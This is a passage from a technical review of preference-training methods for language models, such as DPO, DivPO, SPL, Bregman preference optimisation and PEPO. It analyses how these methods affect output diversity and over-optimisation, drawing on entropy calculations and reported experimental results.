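Preference training can narrow a model's outputs without any separate term against bad responses. RLHF and DPO share an optimum that multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and with the usual small $\beta$ this greatly exaggerates modest preferences. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, express this in terms of votes. If a share $p$ of people prefer one of two responses, the optimal policy gives it a probability proportional to

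$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each and $\beta=0.1$. If 80% of people prefer the first, its probability rises to 99.9999% at DPO's optimum. If only 55% prefer it, its probability still rises to 88%. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO's optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between two equally good answers, so a 9:1 imbalance from earlier training remains.

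A negative-sample term can make this narrowing worse or partly undo it, depending on how likely the unwanted text is.

### When a downward push spreads probability

The softmax update behind the squeezing effect also determines what happens to entropy. Let option $i$ have probability $p_i$, and let $H$ be the entropy. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ against option $y$ changes the entropy by approximately

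$$\Delta H\approx\eta\Big(c_y-\sum_i p_i c_i\Big),\qquad c_i=p_i\,(\log p_i+H)$$

The sum is a weighted average of the $c_i$, and it is never negative. The most likely option has the largest $c_i$, so pushing it down raises the entropy. An option with a probability below $e^{-H}$ has a negative $c_i$, so pushing it down lowers the entropy. (If all options are equally likely, a small step has no effect.)

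In the earlier three-token example, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90. The step against the most likely token raises it to 0.98, and the step against the least likely token lowers it to 0.69. The second most likely token is also below the threshold $e^{-H}$, which is 0.41, so a step against that token lowers the entropy too, to 0.62. Pushing against a plausible response can therefore also narrow the distribution. Mouiche and Bahi reproduced this kind of concentration in ordinary multiclass logistic regression, so it isn't specific to language models.

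An extra penalty on stored rejected responses from another model should reduce diversity, because it falls mainly on words to which the policy already gives low probability. The policy's own rejected responses contain a mixture of likely and less likely words. The first-order effect of penalising the policy's own responses is exactly zero when averaged over everything it might sample, so the effect on diversity depends on which samples the judge rejects.

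Penalising the reference model's greedy response should increase diversity at first, but Sun's stored copies stay the same while the policy changes. In the three-token example, repeatedly penalising the original favourite raises the entropy from 0.90 to 0.98, then lowers it to 0.89 and 0.58. By the third step the former runner-up has 83% of the probability, and the model is more predictable than when it started. Sun's gate may close before this happens, and the SimNPO penalty weakens slightly, but neither guarantees that the penalty stops pushing the policy in time.

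DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen response. Where the chosen and rejected responses share the same preceding text, the upward and downward pushes together change the entropy by about $\eta(c_l-c_w)$, where $c_l$ belongs to the rejected token and $c_w$ to the chosen one. DPO should therefore spread probability out when the rejected token is highly likely and the chosen one is rarer, and concentrate it when the chosen token is the more likely one.

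### Rejecting the common response

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, a method for choosing preference pairs that encourage diversity. DivPO samples a pool of responses from the model and scores them with a reward model. A setting $\rho$ determines how close to the best score a response must be to count as good, and how close to the worst to count as poor. DivPO then takes the most unusual good response as the chosen one and the most common poor response as the rejected one. "Common" can mean that the model gives the response a high probability, that its words occur often in the pool, or that another language model judges it typical. DivPO trains the model on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

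The first test asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation in a fixed format. Before any further training, the model gave the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. The table gives results for 10,000 outputs per model. Distinct values are the number of different names, birthplaces or occupations divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. For DivPO, the table shows results for whichever of two measures of commonness worked better.

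| Method | Distinct values | Valid outputs | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO, stored samples | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| DivPO, stored samples | 45.7% | 97.3% | 0.139 |
| DPO, fresh samples | 8.5% | 100.0% | 0.139 |
| DivPO, fresh samples | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

On fresh samples, DivPO produced more than six times as large a share of distinct values as DPO, with no loss of quality. (The paper describes this as "45.6% more diverse", which is the difference in percentage points.) The small drop under DPO on stored samples may only reflect a larger sample, since training more than doubled the number of valid outputs and the share of distinct values falls as a sample grows. DPO's drop to 8.5% on fresh samples is too large to explain this way.

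That collapse also shows that on-policy data don't protect diversity. The DPO baseline contrasted valid outputs with invalid ones, so nothing in the data favoured one name over another. The likely cause is chance drift, as in the earlier example of two valid solution methods.

Every valid output in this task earned the same reward, so the response DivPO rejected was usually a good answer, rejected only because it was common. Sun's greedy response may often be a good but common answer too. Penalising a good default answer can be deliberate if the aim is variety.

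DivPO changes both the chosen and the rejected response, and no run isolates the effect of either change. The entropy formula suggests that the rejected response matters more, at least at first. If each name is treated as a single option and the entropy over names is 5, "Astrid", with a probability of 10%, has a $c_i$ of 0.27, while a name with a probability of 0.01% has a $c_i$ of −0.0004. Nearly all of the initial rise in entropy would therefore come from making "Astrid" less likely.

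The gains were smaller on less artificial tasks. When the model listed five words for a story with a given title, DivPO with $\rho=30\%$ gave 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its reward was 6.4% lower. When the untrained Llama model wrote full stories from these lists, the stories based on DivPO's words had only 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and 6% more than those based on the untrained model's own lists. Raising $\rho$ to 50% gave even more distinct words but reduced quality.

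### Does a longer-lasting push narrow the output?

If pushing down unlikely text concentrates probability, a loss that never lets up on the stored rejected response should reduce diversity more than DPO does. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, provide a partial test. They rewrite DPO as the task of estimating a ratio. Let

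$$R=e^{-\beta\tilde m}$$

where $\tilde m$ is the margin relative to the reference model. $R$ starts at 1 and approaches zero as the margin grows. Training should make $R$ match the odds that an annotator prefers the rejected response. Any of a large family of error measures, the Bregman divergences, can measure the mismatch, and each gives a different loss. Kim and colleagues call the resulting family Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), and DPO is one member.

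All members push the chosen and rejected responses with equal weight, but the weight changes differently as the margin grows. In DPO it is $\beta R/(1+R)$, which starts at $\beta/2$ and fades to zero. In a member named KLIEP it is $\beta(1+R)$, which never drops below $\beta$. In LSIF it is $2\beta(R^2+1/R)$, which eventually grows without limit. Kim and colleagues' own version, SBA, has the weight

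$$\frac{\beta}{4}\big(R^{\lambda+1}+R^{-\lambda}\big)$$

which starts at the same strength as DPO's. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much attention goes to pairs that already have a large margin.

They trained Pythia-2.8B on a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared BPO with two other families of methods. f-DPO replaces the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with other measures of distance, while f-PO changes how the loss measures the distance between the policy and DPO's optimum. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4 judged the model's response better than the dataset's preferred response.

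| Loss | Win rate | Entropy | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 33.5% | 3.51 | 0.375 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 2.80 | 0.336 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5% | 3.35 | 0.338 |
| f-DPO, slightly towards forward KL | 47.5% | 3.13 | 0.332 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | 53.5% | 2.37 | 0.279 |
| f-PO, Jensen-Shannon | 54.5% | 2.53 | 0.283 |
| BPO, KLIEP | 48.5% | 2.90 | 0.332 |
| BPO, LSIF | 50.5% | 2.91 | 0.321 |
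| BPO, SBA | 57.0% | 3.01 | 0.340 |

DPO reduced entropy considerably, and every f-DPO and f-PO loss with a higher win rate than DPO reduced it further. Some BPO losses improved on DPO in both respects. LSIF did so slightly, while SBA had the highest win rate of all and restored about 30% of the lost entropy. Forward KL, the direction PMPO uses, preserved nearly all the entropy but barely improved on fine-tuning. A small step towards forward KL looks like a much better compromise, because it recovered nearly half of the lost entropy while lowering the win rate by one point.

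The models trained with KLIEP and LSIF ended with slightly more entropy than the DPO model, contrary to the simple expectation that a push away from the rejected response that never fades would lower entropy more. These two losses also keep raising the probability of the chosen response, which may offset the squeezing, whereas a separate negative-sample term only pushes responses down.

Every win rate in the comparison is a multiple of half a point, so the test probably used only 200 prompts. Each win rate would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points, which makes SBA's lead over DPO promising but not conclusive. The trade-off between win rate and entropy also does not always hold. On a summarisation task, the f-PO loss beat DPO on both win rate (52.5% against 47.0%) and entropy (0.302 against 0.276), although SBA beat both methods.

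### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues leave the rejected response alone and change the KL penalty. That penalty equals the policy's cross-entropy with the reference model minus the policy's own entropy, so a single $\beta$ controls both how closely the policy follows the reference model and how varied it is. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy a separate weight $\alpha$. With $m$ and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the plain margins of the policy and the reference model, the loss becomes

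$$-\log\sigma(\alpha m-\beta m_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

SPL's optimum is DPO's optimum with every response's probability raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and then normalised. Setting $\alpha=2\beta$ reduces a 9:1 preference between equally good answers to 3:1. This resembles sampling at a higher temperature, but temperature sampling flattens each token's distribution separately, so nonsense tokens soon appear. SPL flattens the distribution over whole responses and keeps their ranking.

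SPL keeps the two weights within a pair equal, but it weights pairs differently from DPO. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, a pair with a reference margin of −20 starts with a weight of 0.176 and one with a margin of +20 starts with 0.024, whereas DPO gives both 0.05. SPL therefore gives more weight to misranked pairs, the same pairs that open Sun's gate.

Slocum and colleagues tested Mistral-7B using three measures of quality and three of diversity. SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling on all nine pairs of measures, and beat every other sampling method they tried on six. DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, but on the hardest GSM8K problems SPL solved 10% more than DPO with 128 attempts per problem, and matched DPO's result with only 84. Those problems are a subset of a sample of 200, so the advantage may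 depend on very few of them.

### Variety among good answers

Entropy and distinct-word counts give a model credit for varied mistakes. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only valid outputs. They asked models for 32 programs on each of 108 open-ended tasks. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs. Their simplest score is

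$$\frac{\text{number of distinct valid outputs}}{\text{number of samples}}$$

Preference-tuned models scored higher on diversity than models with supervised fine-tuning alone because they wrote many more valid programs, even though they repeated themselves more among those programs. The improvement came mainly from reinforcement learning. DPO's improvement was statistically significant on creative writing but not on code. A second version of the score, which compares outputs in pairs, is flawed because it counts a valid and an invalid program as different. A model that writes the same working program half the time and broken code otherwise would score about 0.5.

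How much diversity DPO removes also depends on how much earlier training left. Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of Olmo 3 through the same stages. In one, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% of the base model's semantic diversity and DPO removed another 23%. In the other, fine-tuning on the outputs of just two teacher models removed 62%, and DPO removed only 4%. A new preference method may therefore cause only a small loss of diversity because the starting model had little left.

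Variety among correct answers has practical value. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The model whose correct answers were twice as varied gained 15 points from a majority vote over 16 attempts, while the other gained 7.

In *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to increase this kind of variety directly by adding a small entropy bonus when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 62.2% without the bonus, 63.2% with a bonus on all solutions, and 64.4% with a bonus on correct solutions only. The share of distinct equations across five solutions to each GSM8K problem rose from 75.0% to 79.3%. That measure includes wrong solutions, but the model with the bonus also made fewer mistakes, so extra errors are unlikely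 to explain the rise. The accuracy gain is less secure, because average accuracy was only 62.8% when the bonus was doubled and 61.7% when it was five times as large.

The bonus is partly a negative push in disguise. For a token with probability $p$, its gradient is proportional to

$$-(1+\log p)\,\nabla p$$

which raises the token if $p$ is below $1/e$ (about 37%) and lowers it otherwise. On correct solutions, the bonus therefore pushes down the model's favourite tokens and raises the rarer ones, which is the spreading effect again. On wrong solutions it would raise unlikely tokens in text that should become less common. Zhu and colleagues' negative-only reinforcement, which preserved pass@256, spread probability from the other side.

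### The missing measurement

Sun reports win rates and response lengths for DPO with Penalization, but no measure of diversity. The longer responses are not evidence of higher or lower diversity, since a model can write the same long answer every time.

Testing it would require several runs with the same starting model, preference pairs and penalty formula, changing only which text is penalised. The softmax analysis predicts the following.

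| Text under penalty | Expected change in entropy, compared with plain DPO |
|---|---|
| Stored rejected response from another model | Falls |
| Greedy response, stored before training | Rises, then may fall |
| Greedy response, regenerated every few steps | Rises, eventually at the expense of quality |
| Random sample from the current policy, unjudged | Little change |

At regular checkpoints, each model would write 16 or 32 responses to several hundred held-out prompts at a fixed temperature. For open-ended prompts, diversity would be measured as the average distance in meaning between responses that a judge rates above a fixed threshold. For mathematics and code, it would be measured as the number of different correct solutions, reported beside pass@k. Tracking the probabilities of the old greedy response and the current most likely response would show whether the penalty had spread probability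 across more answers or only replaced the model's default answer. The experiment would need several random seeds because the differences between losses in Kim and colleagues' comparison are often small.

The comparison should also include plain DPO at higher sampling temperatures and a run with SPL. If either gives the same variety at the same win rate, diversity is not a good reason to generate the extra response for every prompt.

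## Effects on over-optimisation

Preference training that goes on too long usually makes responses worse as well as less varied. In RLHF, the policy learns to exploit errors in the reward model. Gao and colleagues measured this effect, and it also occurred in Abdolmaleki and colleagues' Gemma run. DPO and other offline losses have no separate reward model, yet quality still peaks and then declines, likely because probability drifts to responses the preference data never covered. A negative-sample term could speed up that drift, because it removes probability from bad responses without specifying where it should go. It could also raise peak quality if it removes a mistake the model actually makes.

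### Win rate against distance from the reference model

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a loss that stops pushing once the margin reaches a target), and tried seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's summaries at four points during one pass through the data and again at the end.

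For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. Runs with a small $\beta$, which lets the policy move furthest, did best after about a quarter of the data, then got worse while KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model reached the highest KL and began to decline almost immediately. The largest model hardly declined under IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for RLHF fits these curves, but so does a plain quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, so the fit is weak evidence that the two failures have the same cause. Length doesn't fully explain the over-optimisation, because a version of DPO that penalises long responses over-optimised too, possibly more severely. Neither the DPO loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking pairs had much relation to the win rate, so these training metrics didn't help locate the peak.

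The DPO loss permits this drift even when annotators disagree about a pair and the data contain it in both orders. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, a policy that gives them 0.5 each reaches the lowest possible loss, but so does one that gives them 0.01 each and puts 0.98 on a response that nobody has judged. Real datasets compare only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the policy can drift in a vast number of such directions.

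A small recurrent network was also trained on a single preference pair, in a tree of possible sequences. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Which sequences gained probability varied a lot between repeated DPO runs, so the drift is partly random.

### Moving the reference model

Distance from the original model may not itself cause the decline in quality. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, found the same rise and fall in quality for DPO, IPO and KTO on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on dialogue. They then updated the reference model during training, either by blending a share of the policy into it at every step or by copying the policy into it every few hundred steps. With updating, quality reached a higher peak and was also higher at large KL distances from the original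 model.

This result fits poorly with the idea that a longer push against rejected responses causes the decline. Copying the policy into the reference model resets every relative margin to zero, so DPO's push on each pair returns to its initial strength. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the loss surface normally becomes too flat for training to reverse a fall in the chosen response's probability, and that the reset restores the curvature. In the toy tree, updating the reference model raised the chosen sequence's probability and lowered that of the sequences outside the data.

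On a Llama 3 8B base model, copying the policy into the reference raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 18.2% to 27.7% for DPO and from 14.4% to 28.1% for IPO, but only from 14.2% to 16.5% for KTO. On the instruction-tuned version, DPO's win rate rose by 9.3 points before controlling for length and 2.5 points after, so longer responses probably account for much of the raw gain. Updating the reference too quickly can make the model much worse. When Gorbatovski and colleagues blended 80% of the policy into the reference at every step on a summarisation task, the model lost 75% of its comparisons with plain DPO, though the same setting worked well on Llama.

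### Middling likelihoods and a warning sign

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) looked at the probabilities of the stored responses instead of KL. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and used a reward model to compare their answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models. The best checkpoints had middling log-probabilities for both chosen and rejected responses, rather than the highest for chosen responses and the lowest for rejected ones. DPO and IPO often got worse after about 1,000 steps, roughly half a pass through UltraFeedback.

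Adding a likelihood term for the chosen response didn't fix over-optimisation. The term changed performance only where it changed the likelihood, and it could push the likelihood too high as well as keep it from falling too low. Models that gave the chosen responses higher probability answered factual questions better, so displacement may weaken factual recall while improving open-ended chat.

Under DPO and IPO, entropy over the ten most likely next tokens rose and then fell. It often started falling around the time quality peaked, which makes it a useful warning of over-optimisation. Entropy also rose and then fell in the three-token softmax example after repeated steps against the favourite token. With a hinge loss similar to SLiC, entropy kept rising, but the ten most likely tokens lost total probability and the model became more likely to produce stray tokens, such as words from another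 language. Entropy and the total probability of the top ten tokens are both much easier to track than a win rate, so a developer who adds a negative-sample term could monitor them throughout training.

### What a negative term should do as training lengthens

A term that keeps lowering the probability of stored rejected responses at full strength should make over-optimisation worse. Once those responses are improbable, the term no longer corrects anything the model is likely to write, but it still changes the parameters. Quality should peak earlier than under DPO and fall further, as it did in the unlearning runs with gradient ascent. A floor like Bounded-DPO's would limit the damage from the stored pair, but not from a penalty on a third response.

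A penalty on the greedy response has a known target, which is text the model is already inclined to write. If the three tokens in the softmax example are treated as complete answers and the second most likely one is correct, three steps against the most likely answer raise accuracy from 30% to 83%. If the most likely answer is correct, the same steps lower accuracy from 60% to 7%. The average effect depends on how often the greedy response is worse than whatever replaces it.

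Longer training enlarges both effects. Once the bad response that the model used to favour becomes rare, the penalty no longer corrects a known mistake and acts like a push against any other improbable text. If the penalty fades or a gate switches it off, quality should level off near its peak. Otherwise, quality should eventually decline, even if its peak was higher than DPO's.

Sun reports neither KL nor scores from earlier in training, so this can't be tested with a curve for DPO with Penalization. The search over settings is a rough substitute, because some of the listed runs differ only in the penalty's strength, $\lambda$. The figures below are AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates and lengths in characters, all with the SimNPO penalty.

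| Model and penalty margin | $\lambda$ | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, $\gamma=0$ | 1 | 44.77 | 45.14 | 1,999 |
| | 2 | 47.08 | 44.47 | 2,121 |
| Gemma, $\gamma=0$ | 2 | 73.76 | 78.22 | 1,970 |
| | 4 | 74.13 | 77.47 | 1,999 |
| Gemma, $\gamma=1$ | 1 | 72.88 | 77.22 | 1,981 |
| | 2 | 74.01 | 77.22 | 2,014 |
| | 4 | 74.69 | 76.84 | 2,073 |

Every increase in the penalty made responses longer and raised the raw win rate, while the length-controlled rate fell or stayed the same. This pattern is consistent with over-optimisation towards length, but the falls are all under one point, well within the noise of single runs. Sun also lists only the five best settings for each model, so any stronger penalty that did real damage would be missing from the table.

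Gorbatovski and colleagues' later experiments plotted quality against KL for KTO, one of the methods that treat good and bad responses separately. Quality declined at large KL even though KTO's push against a bad response fades. Abdolmaleki and colleagues' GPT-4 comparison tracked PMPO over training steps rather than KL.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Another group of methods limits which responses can gain probability. Researchers call them pessimistic because they give less credit to responses with little supporting evidence in the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that over-optimisation comes largely from poor use of the available data, and that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent it.

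Suppose the policy puts half its probability on a response to which the reference model gave 1%. That response contributes $0.5\log 50\approx2.0$ to the KL divergence. If the reference model had given it 0.01%, a hundredth of that probability, the contribution would only about double, to 4.3. The $\chi^2$ divergence depends on the average of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ under the policy, and the response's contribution to that average would rise from 25 to 2,500.

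Huang and colleagues use both penalties together. With $z=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, this replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with

$$z+\log z$$

This changes the ranking in the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, where DPO favoured the policy that halved the chosen response's probability. With $\beta=1$, that policy now has a loss of 0.126, while the policy that raises the chosen response's probability to 0.6 has a lower loss of 0.116. The correction weakens when both responses have become very unlikely, because $z$ is then close to zero and the formula is almost the same as DPO's.

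The method has a theoretical guarantee that requires the data to cover only the responses of one good policy, rather than those of every possible policy. But the proof assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the dataset, which is false for datasets like UltraFeedback. Huang and colleagues also show that adding a likelihood term to DPO doesn't give this guarantee in general, which fits Shi and colleagues' results.

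### PEPO: keeping what several models agree on

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption about who wrote the responses. Its method, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), splits the preference data into $L$ separate parts and trains one model on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. The models share a frozen backbone and differ only in small sets of added weights, so the ensemble needs little extra memory. To generate a token, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any model assigns to each candidate, then rescales these minimums to sum to one.

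Suppose one ensemble member gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45. Taking the lower probability for each candidate gives 0.5, 0.05 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.77, 0.08 and 0.15. The second and third candidates, each favoured by only one member, lose most of the probability that member gave them. If drift outside the data is partly random, members trained on different data should drift in different directions, and taking the minimum should remove much of that drift.

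The guarantee depends on how well the data cover a good policy $\pi^*$:

$$C^*=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the stored responses, and the developer doesn't need to know this distribution. If the good policy always gives the same answer and that answer makes up 10% of the data, $C^*$ is 10. If the answer makes up only 0.1%, $C^*$ is 1,000 and PEPO needs correspondingly more data. The known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst value over all policies, which is set by the rarest possible response.

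The proof treats prompts and responses as entries in a finite table, and the amount of data it requires grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. Even with only 100 prompts and 1,000 possible responses to each, that factor is 100 million. The proof also requires at least 75 members for 95% confidence, while the experiments used two to four. The theory therefore motivates the method but doesn't cover the language-model results.

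Barla and colleagues trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, then used Llama 3 70B to compare each one with the model it was trained from on the AlpacaEval prompts. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped considerably. With a large enough ensemble, PEPO's win rate rose and then stayed level. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not give the best checkpoint. The table compares three remedies, each at its best epoch.

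| Win rate over the starting model | PEPO | Chi-squared preference optimisation | DPO plus likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The reported standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the leads are larger than sampling noise, though each result comes from one random seed and the win rates aren't corrected for length. Some of the stability in PEPO's flat curves may reflect less training, because each member sees only its own part of the data and, with three members, makes a third as many updates per epoch as DPO.

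Pessimism may not be the main source of the gain either. In one comparison, the rule with the highest win rate took the ensemble members' average probability and subtracted 0.1 standard deviations, while the theory requires subtracting 1.4 for three members. The comparison isn't clean, because that rule also works on whole responses instead of single tokens, but it suggests that averaging alone could achieve much of the improvement. An ensemble that used only the average would test this.

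A toy experiment gives better support for the claim about unknown data. Barla and colleagues set up three possible answers. The best one made up 93% of the data, but the reference model gave it a probability of only 0.025%. Chi-squared preference optimisation treated this answer as poorly supported and chose another, while PEPO found the best one.

### Regularising hidden states

In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that token probabilities are a poor measure of how far a model's behaviour has changed. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share few tokens but mean nearly the same thing, while "Hit there" differs from "Hi there" by one letter but has a different meaning. Their method, GANPO, adds a penalty on differences between the final hidden states of the policy and the reference model. It trains two small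 networks to tell the two models' states apart, one on chosen responses and one on rejected responses, and trains the policy to make its states harder to distinguish from the reference model's.

Jiang and colleagues report consistent gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 and better robustness when sampling is noisier. However, GANPO compares hidden states on the stored responses, so it constrains new responses only to the extent that their hidden states are similar. It may slow the drift, but it doesn't measure which responses have gained probability.

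### Can pessimism and a negative term work together?

Pessimistic methods don't replace a penalty on a model's own mistakes. If every member of a PEPO ensemble gives a bad default answer a probability of 0.6, the minimum is also 0.6, so taking the minimum doesn't suppress the answer. A penalty on that answer frees probability but doesn't keep it on responses that the data support. In principle, a developer could use both by training each member with the penalty and then combining the members by PEPO's rule.

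In that combination, all the members would start from the same reference model and penalise the same stored greedy responses, so they would probably move towards the same runner-up. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that the runner-up is good.

Updating the reference model suits Sun's method better than GANPO does. Each time training copies the policy into the reference model, it could also generate new greedy responses, so that the penalty always applies to responses the model currently writes. GANPO can also be added to any offline loss, but it would keep the policy's hidden states close to those of the model whose output the penalty pushes it away from.

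To show that a negative-sample term reduces over-optimisation, an experiment would have to run DPO with and without the term, at several values of $\beta$, and record win rate and KL at regular checkpoints. It would mainly compare the highest length-controlled win rate each version reaches. If plain DPO can match the penalised version's peak with a different $\beta$ or a shorter run, the extra term only changes how quickly the policy reaches that peak.
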